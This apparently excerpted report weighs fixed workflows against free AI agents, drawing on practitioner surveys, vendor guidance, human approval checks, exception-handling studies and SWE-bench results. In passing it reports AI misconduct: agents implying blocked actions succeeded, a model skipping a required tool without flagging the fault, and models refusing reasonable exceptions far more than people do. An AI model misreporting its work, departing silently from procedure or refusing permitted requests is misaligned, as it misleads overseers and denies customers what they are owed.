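| Finding | Based on | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 80% use structured workflows | 20 interviews | Teams that define the sequence of tasks in advance |
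| 68% run at most 10 steps | 60 survey answers | Steps the system can run before it needs input from its user |
| 74% use human checks | 31 survey answers | Systems with at least one checking method that involves people |

A structured workflow in this study can be looser than the refund script in the first section, because the team sets the sequence of tasks but the model may decide how to carry out each one. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore without constraints.

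### Why the teams fix the steps

One team automates the work that clinicians do to get an insurer's approval for treatment. Its agent looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and then identifies risks. It does each task by itself but can't change the order. Pan and colleagues found that many teams had adapted an existing business process in this way instead of building an agent to replace a worker.

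The insurance team also learns of its agent's mistakes only later, through a financial loss or a delay to the patient's approval. The team therefore has a second model score its confidence in each answer. Experts review the answers with low scores, plus a random sample of those with high scores.

Another team's agent diagnoses failures in a company's live computer systems. It can read data from those systems but can't change anything. It writes a bug report, and engineers decide what to do. Six of the 20 teams limit their agents to read-only access. A wrong diagnosis can still waste an engineer's time, but the agent can't take down a service by acting on it.

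The team with the unconstrained agent uses it to move programs to a new version of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated copy where it can't damage the real system, and its changes go live only after automated checks. It can safely have this freedom because software can test its work. If a migrated program doesn't compile or fails a test, the agent finds out at once and can try again. The insurance agent gets no such feedback, so its team relies on a fixed order of steps and on experts. This fits the earlier argument that agents can repair only the mistakes they notice.

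Teams whose agents deal with outside customers described the tightest controls. They limit the agent to selected document collections, fix its sequence of actions and require a person's approval at critical steps. Many teams release an agent to their own employees first, because mistakes there do less harm and an expert is close by.

Seventeen of the 20 interviewed teams call the model directly from their own code, without a ready-made agent framework. Some wanted to connect the agent to their own systems, others found the basic loop easy to write, and others worked under company security rules that prohibited outside libraries. Two teams had started with a framework and dropped it before going into production.

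### What the survey figures can support

The 68 percent figure comes from a survey question about how many steps can run "until user input is required". Pan and colleagues present it as evidence that production agents follow static workflows, but the question doesn't measure that. A support agent that chooses its own actions might look up an order, reply and then wait for the customer's next message. That is a run of only a couple of steps, even though nobody scripted the agent's path and no employee is supervising it. A fully scripted pipeline could run 20 steps without input and count as a long run.

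When Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research projects, agents typically took more steps before user input. They infer that teams reduce autonomy as systems move toward production. That is plausible, but they compared different systems at one time rather than following the same systems as they matured. Agents with short runs may be more likely to reach production, or research projects may involve longer tasks.

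The paper's summary also claims more than the survey question supports when it says that 74 percent of deployed agents "depend primarily on human evaluation". Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, so the survey can't show which one a team relied on most. The human methods included expert review, checking citations by hand and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the system fail. A team whose only human evaluation was some red teaming before release would count towards the 74 percent. Respondents also ticked model-based judging (52 percent) and rule-based checks (42 percent).

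The samples are also small. Even random samples of this size would give 95 percent confidence intervals of about 58 to 92 percent for structured workflows, 56 to 79 percent for short runs and 57 to 86 percent for human checks. These samples were not random, because Pan and colleagues recruited through their professional networks, a Berkeley course and summit on agents, and social media. Most of the interviewed teams are in the Americas. The two samples also differ. Only 15 percent of the interviewed teams used an outside framework, compared with 61 percent of those who answered that question in the survey. It is hard to say which way the selection biases the results, since companies with very autonomous agents may be keener to talk about them or more secretive.

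The interviewed teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3, which are now several versions old. Pan and colleagues present their findings as evidence of how practitioners approach deployment, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The teams' reasons are therefore more useful than the percentages, because some of them, such as an insurer's slow feedback, still apply when models improve.

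### What the companies that sell agents advise

In December 2024, Anthropic recommended using the simplest system that works, which for many applications is a single model call with some retrieved documents and worked examples. It recommended workflows for well-defined tasks that need predictable results, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can foresee the number of steps and the developer has some trust in the model's decisions. It also warned that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

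OpenAI recommends agents for three kinds of work that conventional automation has handled badly: work that needs judgement, work governed by rules that have grown too complicated to maintain, and work that involves a lot of free text or conversation. For anything else, it says, a deterministic program may be enough. One of its examples of judgement is deciding whether to approve a refund. The shop's procedure in the first section needs almost no judgement, because its only rules are a 30-day limit and a 200-dollar limit, which code can check. If the shop instead refunded any customer with a reasonable complaint, deciding which complaints were reasonable would take judgement.

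A commentator outside these companies makes a similar distinction. Jason Bloomberg's guest column for SiliconANGLE, *Why AI agents might not be right for you* (2026), recommends deterministic software for tasks with one right answer, such as payroll, and agents for tasks that may have none, such as business forecasting.

The advice differs more on which design to try first. In 2024, Anthropic recommended adding agents only when simpler designs fell short. Its *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (March 2026) recommends trying a single agent first, with the steps written into its prompt, and splitting the work into a workflow only if the agent can't handle it reliably.

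This change is partly a difference in definition. In the 2026 article, "workflow" mostly means several agents working in a set order, each making its own decisions, which is more complicated than the chains of model calls that Anthropic described in 2024. But steps in a single agent's prompt are also advisory, so a developer who tries this approach for refunds should check the order of the agent's tool calls as well as its results.

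By June 2026, Anthropic was promoting a third arrangement, in which the model writes a script for the task at hand and the script coordinates other agents. *A harness for every task* (2026) describes this feature of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its reasons resemble the arguments for putting code in charge. During long tasks, a single agent may stop early, for instance after 35 of 50 items in a security review. It also tends to favour its own findings when asked to check them, and it can lose track of the original instructions. Anthropic says workflows written in advance are usually more generic because they must cover every edge case. The new feature often uses many more tokens, and Anthropic recommends it for complex, valuable tasks.

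All of this advice comes from companies with something to sell. Anthropic and OpenAI charge by the token, and agents generally use more tokens than a short script. OpenAI also says that frameworks are cumbersome for complex work if they make developers define every branch in advance as a graph. In the same passage, it recommends its own Agents SDK, which doesn't require this. The criticism may be right, but a firm selling graph-based software would say the same feature gives developers control. Anthropic's remark that a single model call is often enough deserves more weight, because it advises developers to use less of the company's product.

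### Companies that changed their approach

Few companies have publicly described how they moved from one design to the other, and most accounts come from vendors. For example, LangChain published its 2024 account of companies wanting more control alongside the release of its own library.

Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, a white paper for business customers, describes a move in the opposite direction. Tines, which sells workflow software to security and IT teams, used Claude to replace complex, multi-step security operations with a single agent that works out the logic as it runs. Anthropic reports a hundredfold improvement in "time-to-value", a sales term for how soon a customer benefits. That doesn't measure how often the agent is wrong or skips a step. A workflow vendor replacing workflows with an agent is mildly surprising, but Tines was also promoting a new product, and Anthropic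 supplied the model.

Gradient Labs, another company in the white paper, sells customer-support agents to financial firms. Its agent interprets the customer's question and then carries out the relevant SOP. Anthropic reports that the agent resolves 80 to 90 percent of cases. That figure counts the cases the agent closed, whether or not it followed the procedure, so a bank would also need to know how often it followed the procedure.

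In the survey, only 39 percent of practitioners had compared their agent with another solution, such as ordinary software or human staff. Of those, 83 percent preferred the agent. These percentages are consistent with 10 people out of 12. The respondents had also built the agents they were judging. A better test would run the old and new systems on the same cases and count errors and skipped steps in both, but none of these accounts includes one.

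### What a human approval point adds

An approval point pauses a run before a particular action. The software saves the state of the case, shows a person what the agent proposes to do, and continues only after that person agrees. This lets the person catch a mistake before the agent acts, while it is still easy to correct. The software also adds the approver's identity to the step log, which an auditor can use.

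Anthropic describes agents that pause for human feedback at checkpoints or when they get stuck. If the model decides when to pause, it will continue when it fails to detect a problem, so software has to enforce any important pause.

OpenAI suggests handing a case to a person when the agent has failed too many times, for example by repeatedly misunderstanding what a customer wants, or when it is about to do something sensitive, irreversible or expensive, such as cancelling an order. A limit on failures won't catch an agent that confidently chooses the wrong order, because it hasn't visibly struggled, so only the check before the action can stop that mistake. OpenAI also recommends rating each tool's risk by whether it can change records, whether its effects are reversible, what permissions it needs and how much money is involved.

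Approval also takes time. The delay matters little for most of the interviewed teams, because 15 of their 20 systems can run in the background. Some teams told Pan et al. that an agent taking five minutes was still more than ten times faster than giving the task to a colleague. Teams that build voice agents have much less time for approvals, because a caller won't wait in silence while someone reads a request.

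Staff time is the other limit. Suppose the shop handles 500 refunds a day, 50 of them over 200 dollars, and a careful review takes two minutes. Reviewing the large refunds takes 100 minutes a day, while reviewing all of them would take almost 17 hours. If the shop required approval for every refund, it would need more staff or get hastier reviews, so requiring approval only for large refunds may provide better oversight.

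### Do reviewers catch the mistakes?

The published evidence does not establish how well human checking catches agents' errors. The 74 percent in Pan and colleagues' survey shows that checking is common, but the survey did not record how many errors people find or miss. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's guidance gives a figure for this.

Some reviewers may approve out of habit. As the first section mentioned, strict checklists can make people worse at noticing mistakes in the checklist. Reviewers who read only the agent's summary can also be misled, since agents sometimes imply that a blocked action went through. Where errors take months to appear, as in insurance, reviewers rarely learn which ones they let through.

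In one team that Pan and colleagues interviewed, the agent recommends a fix and an engineer implements it. Because the engineer has to understand the fix well enough to do this, they may review it more closely than if they only had to click a button to approve it. Pan and colleagues did not test this.

A company can't judge its reviewers by how often they approve. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 refund requests are faulty. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 20 approves 98 percent of requests, while one who approves everything without reading approves 100 percent and lets all 20 faulty requests through.

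The company could measure the difference by planting faulty requests, linked to dummy orders so that no money can go out, among the real ones. If a reviewer caught 40 of 50 planted faults, the catch rate would be 80 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 67 to 89 percent. At that rate, about four of the 20 real faults would get through. The planted faults should resemble the mistakes that agents make, such as a refund on the wrong order from the same customer, because obvious faults would inflate the catch rate.

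Experts can estimate how many errors the second model misses by checking answers in the insurance team's random sample that the model scored highly. A company could check its human reviewers the same way, by having a colleague reexamine a random sample of approved cases using the customer's message and the order record but not the agent's summary.

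## What happens when a case does not fit the procedure?

When a case doesn't fit the procedure, an agent may refuse, guess, pass the case to a person, or apply a rule that wasn't written for that case. In published tests, mostly of models from 2024 and 2025, agents refused far more often than people would, and their guesses were often wrong. Enforcing the steps can make matters worse when an agent needs to see ahead or when the procedure contains a mistake.

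The shop's refund procedure could fail a customer in three ways:

- Nobody foresaw the case. A courier delivers a customer's headphones five weeks late, and they don't work. The procedure counts 30 days from the order, so the agent should refuse, although she has owned them for one day.
- A step depends on a later step. A customer bought the same headphones 12 days ago and again 45 days ago, and writes that they have stopped working. An agent that has read the whole procedure knows that the order's age decides the outcome, so it has a reason to ask which pair she means. An agent that has received only the instruction to find her order may simply take the latest one.
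- The procedure is wrong. The shop has extended its limit to 60 days, but nobody has updated the text. An agent that follows it exactly will refuse customers whom the shop owes money.

### Refusing and guessing in unforeseen cases

In *Teaching AI to Handle Exceptions*, DiSorbo, Ju and Aral (2025) asked people and 13 models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude Opus 4, about a company that accepts shirts back only in their original condition. A customer wants to return a shirt that arrived torn. Of the people asked, 72.7 percent would accept the return, while the models nearly always refused. o1's explanation was that the shirt was not in its original condition and so did not qualify.

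The models' decisions also depended little on how badly a case broke the rule. When a friend had set a limit of $10 for flour and it cost $10.01, 92.3 percent of people bought it. GPT-4o refused, even when told to reason from consequences, because the friend might be upset. The study tested six scenarios at ten degrees of violation each. People refused significantly less often than OpenAI's models in all 60 combinations, and less often than Google's Gemini models, the most flexible group, in 48.

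These results don't establish that the models were wrong. The shirt question asked only whether to process the return, but a new employee would probably ask a supervisor. People answering a hypothetical question also lose nothing if the customer's claim is false. Kang and colleagues ran 20 airline tasks in which simulated customers invented reasons why they qualified for a forbidden change. An agent with only the policy text gave in on 20 percent of attempts. With the verifier described earlier, which accepts a fact about eligibility only if a tool result confirms it, the agent gave in on about 9 percent. Under that rule, the customer with the late parcel could prove her case from the courier's records, but the customer with the torn shirt would need evidence beyond her own account.

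Agents that improvise can do worse than agents that refuse. In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents*, Xia, Jazdi and colleagues (2024) had agents run a factory storage station with conveyors and a robot arm. Each agent received an SOP for normal operation and a running log of events. The SOP covered 68 of the 100 test cases. GPT-4o gave the right command in all of those, but in only 41 percent of the other 32. Xia and colleagues observed that the agents usually fell back on common sense when the SOP didn't cover a situation.

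How well a model followed the SOP did not predict how well it managed without it. The small model Qwen2 7B was right in 63 percent of routine cases and 69 percent of unexpected ones. In the unexpected cases, most of GPT-4o's commands were wrong, but human raters gave its explanations an average of 4.0 out of 5 for plausibility. A supervisor who judged a proposed action by the agent's explanation could easily approve a bad one. However, a command counted as right only if it matched the one on file, so some of the "wrong" commands may have been sensible alternatives.

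### Customers who leave the path

Sometimes the procedure covers the request, but the customer doesn't follow the steps. *FlowAgent* (Shi, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tested three such situations, in which simulated customers changed or cancelled their request, skipped ahead or went back, or gave an unrelated answer to a question.

Their system lists, for each tool and each kind of reply, the steps that must come first, and software blocks the action until those steps are done. Answering a question outside the workflow has no prerequisites, so the agent can do that at any time. In a hospital booking, a patient can switch hospitals midway, and the agent goes back to check the new one. But if the patient says "Just tell me the result of the appointment", the software stops the agent from announcing a booking it hasn't made.

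The table shows the percentage of conversations in which GPT-4o achieved the customer's main goal, for one set from Shi and colleagues' company and two public sets. "Off the path" means the customer made at least some requests of the three kinds above.

| Conversations | Procedure as text, on the path | Procedure as text, off the path | FlowAgent, on the path | FlowAgent, off the path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
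| Company's own | 62.5% | 18.0% | 67.7% | 32.0% |
| STAR | 40.2% | 4.6% | 42.8% | 10.2% |
| SGD | 34.6% | 3.3% | 32.8% | 7.2% |

Shi and colleagues call FlowAgent's decline slight, but its success rate fell by more than half on every test set. It still did about twice as well as the text version when conversations left the expected path. Some of that advantage may come from the prompts, because the text version's agent was told to apologise when a question fell outside its workflows, while FlowAgent was told to keep the conversation going.

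The agent usually replied well to an unexpected message but had more trouble completing the task afterward. When Shi and colleagues scored single replies, Qwen2 72B with FlowAgent passed on 72 percent of off-path messages in the company's own set and 68 percent of ordinary ones. Over whole conversations, off-path messages lowered its success rate from 44 to 30 percent. These messages seldom require a tool call, so they are easier to answer, but the agent must then return to the right step and finish the task with the changed details.

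### When the agent can't see the later branches

In Schabert and Peters's results, releasing one step at a time helped in some domains and hurt in others. The table gives the change in grounded success rate when their server did this instead of giving the model the whole text. The last column gives the smallest and largest changes among the four models, calculated from rounded scores.

| Procedure | Average change (points) | Range across models |
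|---|---|---|
| Traffic spoofing | +39.8 | +20 to +59 |
| Patient intake | +13.3 | −7 to +52 |
| Business verification | +7.6 | −2 to +18 |
| Dangerous goods | +3.1 | −5 to +21 |
| Content flagging | +2.5 | 0 to +7 |
| Order fulfilment | +2.5 | 0 to +7 |
| Aircraft inspection | −2.2 | −8 to +1 |
| Customer service | −3.4 | −16 to +12 |
| Sorting sellers' emails | −3.5 | −15 to +3 |
| Referral fraud, simple | −6.4 | −9 to −5 |
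| Referral fraud, complex | −14.0 | −22 to −10 |
| Video classification | −21.6 | −31 to −16 |

Some of these averages are weak evidence. The average for patient intake rose mainly because GLM 5 went from 48 to 100 percent, while two of the other models did slightly worse. Each model's score on a procedure is also based on 30 to 274 cases, and Schabert and Peters did not calculate confidence intervals for individual procedures. The results at the two ends of the table are more convincing because all four models' scores changed in the same direction. Scores on traffic spoofing improved because models given the whole text had often abandoned the procedure.

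When steps were released one at a time, almost every correct answer on video classification and referral fraud came from a run that followed the procedure. The lower grounded scores on these two tasks therefore reflect more wrong answers, not a side effect of the adherence measure.

Schabert and Peters attribute these losses to the model's inability to look ahead. In a branching procedure, later tests determine which facts matter now. A model with the whole text can compare the case with every possible outcome before it chooses a branch, but a model given one instruction at a time must choose from that instruction alone. If it chooses badly, it can't see the branch it should have taken. The results on the complex fraud procedure, a branching decision tree, fit this explanation. The three larger models scored 94 to 96 percent with the full text and 83 to 85 percent with one step at a time.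 Ministral, the smallest model, fell from 60 to 38 percent, even though it gained from enforcement overall.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it separately. Showing the model the whole tree while still controlling the order would test it. Other designs avoid the problem by giving the whole procedure to whatever component chooses the branch. Kang and colleagues' verifier reads the entire graph and sends the agent the next few steps together when they are already certain. Schabert and Peters suggest extending their server to select the branch based on the tool results.

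### When the procedure is wrong

Schabert and Peters also found two defects that made agents give wrong answers even when they followed the procedure. The first was in the customer service procedure, where a decision tree near the end sorted cases into "resolved" and "escalated". It tested for escalation first, so a model could mark a case as escalated before considering whether the problem was already solved. The shop's procedure would have the same defect if the line sending all complaints about faulty goods to staff came before the line on paying for recent orders.

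In pilot runs, agents that received one step at a time scored 14 points lower on this procedure than agents with the whole text. The step logs showed where the runs went wrong. An agent built to revise procedures then put the test for "resolved" first, which took under a minute, and the gap shrank to 4 points. Schabert and Peters trace the remainder to a different fault in one of the same steps. (The pilot used the same cases as the main experiment, so the correction may suit those cases better than new ones.)

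The other defect was in the benchmark's warehouse tool, which was meant to check whether a package's barcode matches its order. The tool based its answer on whether the order number was even, and it disagreed with the answer key in 62 of 150 cases, or 41 percent. An agent that followed the procedure perfectly could therefore have scored at most 58.7 percent.

DeepSeek V3.2 scored 45 percent when it received the procedure one step at a time and used the tool as instructed. It scored 57 percent when it received the whole procedure at once, because it skipped the tool and read the match from a field in the case data. Skipping the tool helped only a little, since 57 percent is still slightly below the best score possible with the broken tool.

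Strict checklists also make human workers worse at catching errors in the checklists, according to a 2005 article by Suzanne de Treville and colleagues that Schabert and Peters cite. An agent with the whole text has some room to work around a bad step. But DeepSeek V3.2 didn't report that the tool was faulty, so a company looking only at its answers would not have learned of the fault. The agents that followed the steps failed consistently, and Schabert and Peters used the logs to find the cause. Enforcing a defective procedure therefore makes the defect easier to find if the company reads its logs, but more harmful if it doesn't.

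Turning the procedure into a graph doesn't remove its mistakes. Kang and colleagues warn that their generated graphs may copy errors from the original policy or add restrictions it doesn't contain, and say the policy's owners should review the graphs.

### Ways out of a workflow

A workflow can pass a case that doesn't fit to a person, which is the safest remedy when a mistake can't be undone. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (Xia, 2026), the dissertation that includes the storage station, lists the continued need for human intervention in safety-critical conditions among its limitations. Handling these cases takes staff time. If the shop receives 500 refund requests a day, and 5 percent of them don't fit the procedure and take ten minutes each, staff spend over four hours a day on them.

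The agent also has to transfer cases to a person at the right time. Besides the premature transfers mentioned earlier, Kang and colleagues traced eight failures to the agent not transferring a case when it should have. Their graphs also refuse any unsupported request and transfer only those that must go to a person. The shop's state machine has a similar weakness. It sends every order over 30 days old to the Refuse state, so no one on the staff would hear about the late parcel. The shop could fix this by offering each refused customer a review by a person, though staff would then have to read more hopeless appeals.

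Alternatively, the workflow can hand the case to an agent that is free to choose its own steps. This is faster than waiting for staff, but the agent may be as strict as the workflow it replaces. DiSorbo and colleagues tried to make models more flexible by telling them to apply an ethical framework, which failed, and by having them reason step by step, which helped only slightly. Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked much better. After training on just 50 human decisions and the reasons behind them, OpenAI's models came closer to people's judgements, even in scenarios unrelated to the training examples. Training on the decisions alone helped less. A shop could easily collect 50 such decisions with reasons, but it should take them from staff who know how lenient it wants to be.

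An agent that is free to leave the procedure also loses the protection of a fixed order of steps, unless software still controls its riskier tools. FlowAgent combines free conversation with such controls. With similar controls, the shop's agent could look up the courier's records and explain the delay, but the 30-day rule would still block the payment until a person approved the exception.

The third remedy is to add more branches to the graph. Shi and colleagues describe a patient who pauses a booking to ask about a medical condition and then resumes it, which would require many extra links in a conventional workflow. To allow three kinds of interruption at each of the six steps from Find order to Notify, the shop would need 18 links out and 18 back, and someone would have to test them all. Software that stores the agent's position can replace most of the return links with a single rule.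 Kang and colleagues' system similarly records a separate position for each request, so a customer can raise a second request without losing her place in the first.

Extra branches are worth building for recurring exceptions, but they can cover only cases that somebody has thought of. Counting the 30 days from delivery instead of from the order would fix the late parcel case without a new branch. A member of staff would first have to notice such a case and tell whoever maintains the procedure.

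## Do fixed workflows still pay as models improve?

Fixed workflows have less of an accuracy advantage than they used to. The clearest evidence comes from software repair, where researchers have run fixed pipelines and free agents on the same tasks. In 2024 a fixed pipeline beat every open-source agent, and in early 2025 pipelines and agents running the same model did about equally well. By October 2026, the best free agents solved far more tasks than a simplified version of the 2024 pipeline. But the pipeline used far fewer tokens, and a better model is not by itself proof that a required step took place.

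### Agentless and the agents of 2024

Most evaluations of software repair use SWE-bench, a collection of real problems that programmers reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. The system receives a program's source code and one report, then writes a patch, or change to the code. Hidden tests check whether the patch fixes the problem without breaking anything else.

Most research groups were building agents for this work when Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *AGENTLESS*, asked whether it needed an agent at all. Their pipeline, first released in July 2024, always takes the same steps:

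1. The model reads a list of the program's files and picks the likeliest places for the fault. A text search adds candidates, and the pipeline keeps three files.
2. The model reads only the headings of the functions and classes in those files, picks the relevant ones, then reads their code and chooses where to edit.
3. The model writes 40 candidate patches.
4. The model writes 40 versions of a test that should reproduce the problem. Software runs them on the original code, discards those that don't reproduce it, and keeps the most common of the rest.
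5. Software runs the program's existing tests and the new test on every patch, drops the patches that do worse, and submits the most common one left.

In Agentless, the model never chooses the next action and can't run commands. With GPT-4o, Agentless solved 32 percent of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, a subset of SWE-bench, at an average of 70 cents per task. SWE-agent, an open-source agent with its own tools for searching and editing code, solved 18.3 percent with the same model at $2.53 per task. Eight closed commercial systems scored higher than Agentless, and the best solved 43 percent. OpenAI adopted Agentless to demonstrate the coding ability of GPT-4o and o1.

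Xia and colleagues blamed the agents' poor results on the models of the time. Agents misused their tools, chose badly from a wide range of possible actions, and couldn't filter out misleading information, so an early mistake affected everything after it. But their experiment doesn't show how much the fixed order of steps helped, because Agentless also chose among 40 attempts. An agent without a fixed workflow might also have done better if it had made many attempts and picked one. The tests that Agentless used to pick a patch were also unreliable. It produced a test that reproduced the problem for 213 of the 300 tasks, but the developers' own fix passed only 94 of those tests.

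### One model in both kinds of system

*Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, warns that benchmark scores mix the effects of the model and its harness, or scaffold. Running one model in several harnesses separates these effects.

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *PatchPilot*, built a pipeline that extends Agentless. When no patch passes the tests, it revises the best one instead of starting again. Their comparison uses SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks that people had checked for solvability, and every system ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

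| System | Who controls the steps | Tasks solved | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchPilot | Code | 53.6% | $0.99 |
| OpenHands | Model | 53.0% | $2.19 |
| AutoCodeRover | Code sets the phases, model directs the search | 51.8% | $4.50 |
| Agentless | Code | 50.8% | $1.19 |

The best and worst systems are 14 tasks apart, which could easily be chance. A fixed order therefore made no measurable difference to accuracy, but it cut the cost by about half compared with OpenHands. Li and colleagues took the other systems' figures from published results. The Agentless pipeline also gained from a better model, rising from 32 percent on SWE-bench Lite with GPT-4o to 40.7 percent with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

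Li and colleagues also claim that pipelines give more stable results. They ran PatchPilot and OpenHands three times each with GPT-4o on 45 tasks that both systems had solved before. PatchPilot solved 30, 32 and 35 of them, and OpenHands solved 15, 20 and 21. Three runs are too few to establish which system varies less, and the totals don't show whether a system solved the same tasks each time. The earlier successes presumably came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the test better measures how well each system works with a weaker model. PatchPilot still solved 72 percent of the tasks on average, while OpenHands solved 41 percent. This fits Schabert and Peters's finding that the smallest model gained most from enforced steps, although OpenHands may simply have suited Claude better.

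By 2026, the comparison favoured free agents. Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026), in *Pairing Matters*, ran three open-weight models, each small enough for a single graphics processor, in six harnesses on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The table gives the number of tasks solved, with the millions of tokens used per solved task in brackets:

| Harness | Qwen3-Coder-Next | GLM-4.7-Flash | Devstral Small |
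|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 39 (0.1) | 23 (0.2) | 17 (0.2) |
| AutoCodeRover | 19 (4.8) | 28 (1.2) | 27 (1.1) |
| OpenCode | 61 (26.3) | 51 (6.9) | 44 (6.9) |
| OpenHands | 63 (15.6) | 42 (5.1) | 54 (4.3) |
| mini-SWE-agent | 57 (9.5) | 49 (6.2) | 22 (9.9) |
| SWE-agent | 22 (87.8) | 51 (11.0) | 31 (6.7) |

The best free agent solved between 24 and 37 more tasks than Agentless, depending on the model. This gap overstates the weakness of pipelines, because Zhao and colleagues had Agentless write one patch instead of 40 and left out its tests. Missing or inadequate checks accounted for 41 percent of Agentless's failures with Devstral. But restoring the tests would probably not close the gap. When Li and colleagues added tests to PatchPilot, its score on SWE-bench Lite rose by only 3 points, and adding revision raised it by nearly 4 more.

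A free agent can also do much worse than a pipeline if the model and harness don't suit each other. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved only 22 tasks in SWE-agent, and it got stuck or used up its budget in 95 percent of its failures. Agentless makes about four model calls and stops. Each system attempted each task only once, so small differences in the table mean little.

With Qwen3-Coder-Next, OpenHands solved 24 more of the 100 tasks than Agentless, but it used about 980 million tokens in total, compared with roughly 4 million for Agentless. That is about 41 million more tokens for each extra task solved. Token counts don't translate directly into money, because prompt caching makes repeated text cheaper to process. A company could try the Agentless pipeline first and give only its failures to an agent, but it would need better tests than Agentless had in 2024 to recognise the failures.

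Free agents have no such advantage on a task that needs only one step. *Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) tested a 32-billion-parameter model, trained by its developers for SWE-agent, on writing single functions. The model scored 66.6 when asked directly and 39.6 inside SWE-agent with a limit of ten steps. With 75 steps it reached 63.5, so the agent loop needed many more steps to get about the same result as asking directly. But a smaller model from the same family did better inside SWE-agent than without it, scoring 24.5 against 5.9.

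### The benchmark wears out

OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) gives two reasons. OpenAI audited the 27.6 percent of tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 percent of them, or about one in six of all tasks in the benchmark, had tests that rejected working solutions. Models had also seen some of the problems and their solutions in training.

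These faults matter less when comparing two harnesses that run the same model, because the tests and the memorised answers are the same for both. They matter more when comparing results from different years, since a newer model may have memorised more of the answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs its own model tests, rates the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. It also made major improvements to its scaffold in February 2026, so differences between its scores from before and after that date reflect changes to the scaffold as well as the model.

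OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, which has longer tasks, but that benchmark needed repairs too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code solved 99.4 percent of the remaining 642. None of the systems tested was a fixed pipeline, so the result shows how much agents have improved but not how well a current pipeline would do.

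### Agents with little more than a command line

The developers of SWE-agent dropped most of its structure in a newer agent, mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model a command line and almost nothing else. They set out to make an agent 100 times simpler that worked nearly as well. According to *The minimal AI software engineering agent*, the agent itself takes about 100 lines of code and solves 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified with Gemini 3 Pro.

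Simple harnesses lowered scores more with earlier models. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 52.8 percent of SWE-bench Verified in mini-SWE-agent, 63.2 percent in SWE-agent with its extra tools, and 63.7 percent in Anthropic's own scaffold. According to the survey, settings such as the number of retries don't always match, so the 10-point gap may not come entirely from the tools.

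Dan and colleagues found almost no gap with two strong models from 2026. They ran three open-weight models on all 642 tasks in mini-SWE-agent and in two agents with separate tools for reading, searching and editing:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The choice of harness explained 0.3 percent of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7 percent, and the choice of task 32 percent. The harness's share is small partly because scores near 100 percent leave little room for a harness to help. The harness mattered most for Inkling, the weakest of the three models. In Zhao and colleagues' test of small models, it changed scores by 28 to 44 points. The two studies suggest that a capable model needs less help from its harness. But Dan and colleagues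 compared only free agents, so their result is better evidence about extra tools than about fixed steps.

The harness still affected token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, the simplest design. This may be because a model with only a command line has to do more of the work in text.

SWE-bench now compares models by running them all in mini-SWE-agent, because a plain loop adds little of its own to the results. This makes sense for ranking models, but it doesn't show which system works best for a particular model. Devstral Small, for example, solved 54 tasks in OpenHands and 22 in mini-SWE-agent.

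### The bitter lesson

Agent builders often explain results like these with "the bitter lesson", the title of a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Rich Sutton. He argued that researchers in fields such as chess and speech recognition repeatedly built their own knowledge into AI systems, and that general methods using more computing power later overtook those systems. Applied to agents, the argument is that a workflow is designed around the limits of the models available at the time, and prevents newer models without those limits from using a better approach.

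Agentless showed the model file names, then headings, then code, because the models of 2024 were bad at exploring a program on their own. Li and colleagues found that adding summaries of the relevant functions to the instructions for their own system, PatchPilot, helped GPT-4o but not Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini, which could apparently work out what the functions did by reading them.

Developers now train models to work in a loop, so a pipeline that forbids a model from running commands leaves some of its skills unused. Zhao and colleagues report that Qwen3-Coder-Next's training emphasised long coding tasks, tool use and recovery from failed commands. Mistral developed Devstral Small with the makers of OpenHands, which may be why the model did best in OpenHands.

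CodeStory, a company that sells coding tools, invoked Sutton's bitter lesson when it announced a score of 62.2 percent on SWE-bench Verified. Li and colleagues report that its agent cost about $20 per task, 20 times as much as PatchPilot, and scored 8.6 points higher. That is consistent with Sutton's argument, which is about what works when computing power becomes cheap. At today's prices, a company might still prefer PatchPilot's pipeline.

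The best reply to the bitter lesson is that some steps have nothing to do with a model's weaknesses. The shop requires approval for refunds over 200 dollars because it wants a person to take responsibility for large payments, and it would keep that rule even for an excellent employee. A better model would make fewer mistakes before the approval step, but it couldn't supply the approval. Agentless, by contrast, has no step the software's owner would insist on, so nothing is lost if an agent finds the right fix another way.

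Lower cost is a weaker argument for fixed workflows, because better models also use fewer tokens to finish a task. Zhao and colleagues estimated from public records that GPT-5 in OpenHands solved 70 of their 100 tasks, using about 1 million tokens per solved task. Small models in the same harness used 4.3 to 15.6 million. GPT-5 still used at least five times as many tokens per solved task as Agentless with the small models, and tokens from a large model usually cost more. But where an agent solves many more tasks than a fixed workflow, the workflow's savings may not justify the tasks it fails to solve.

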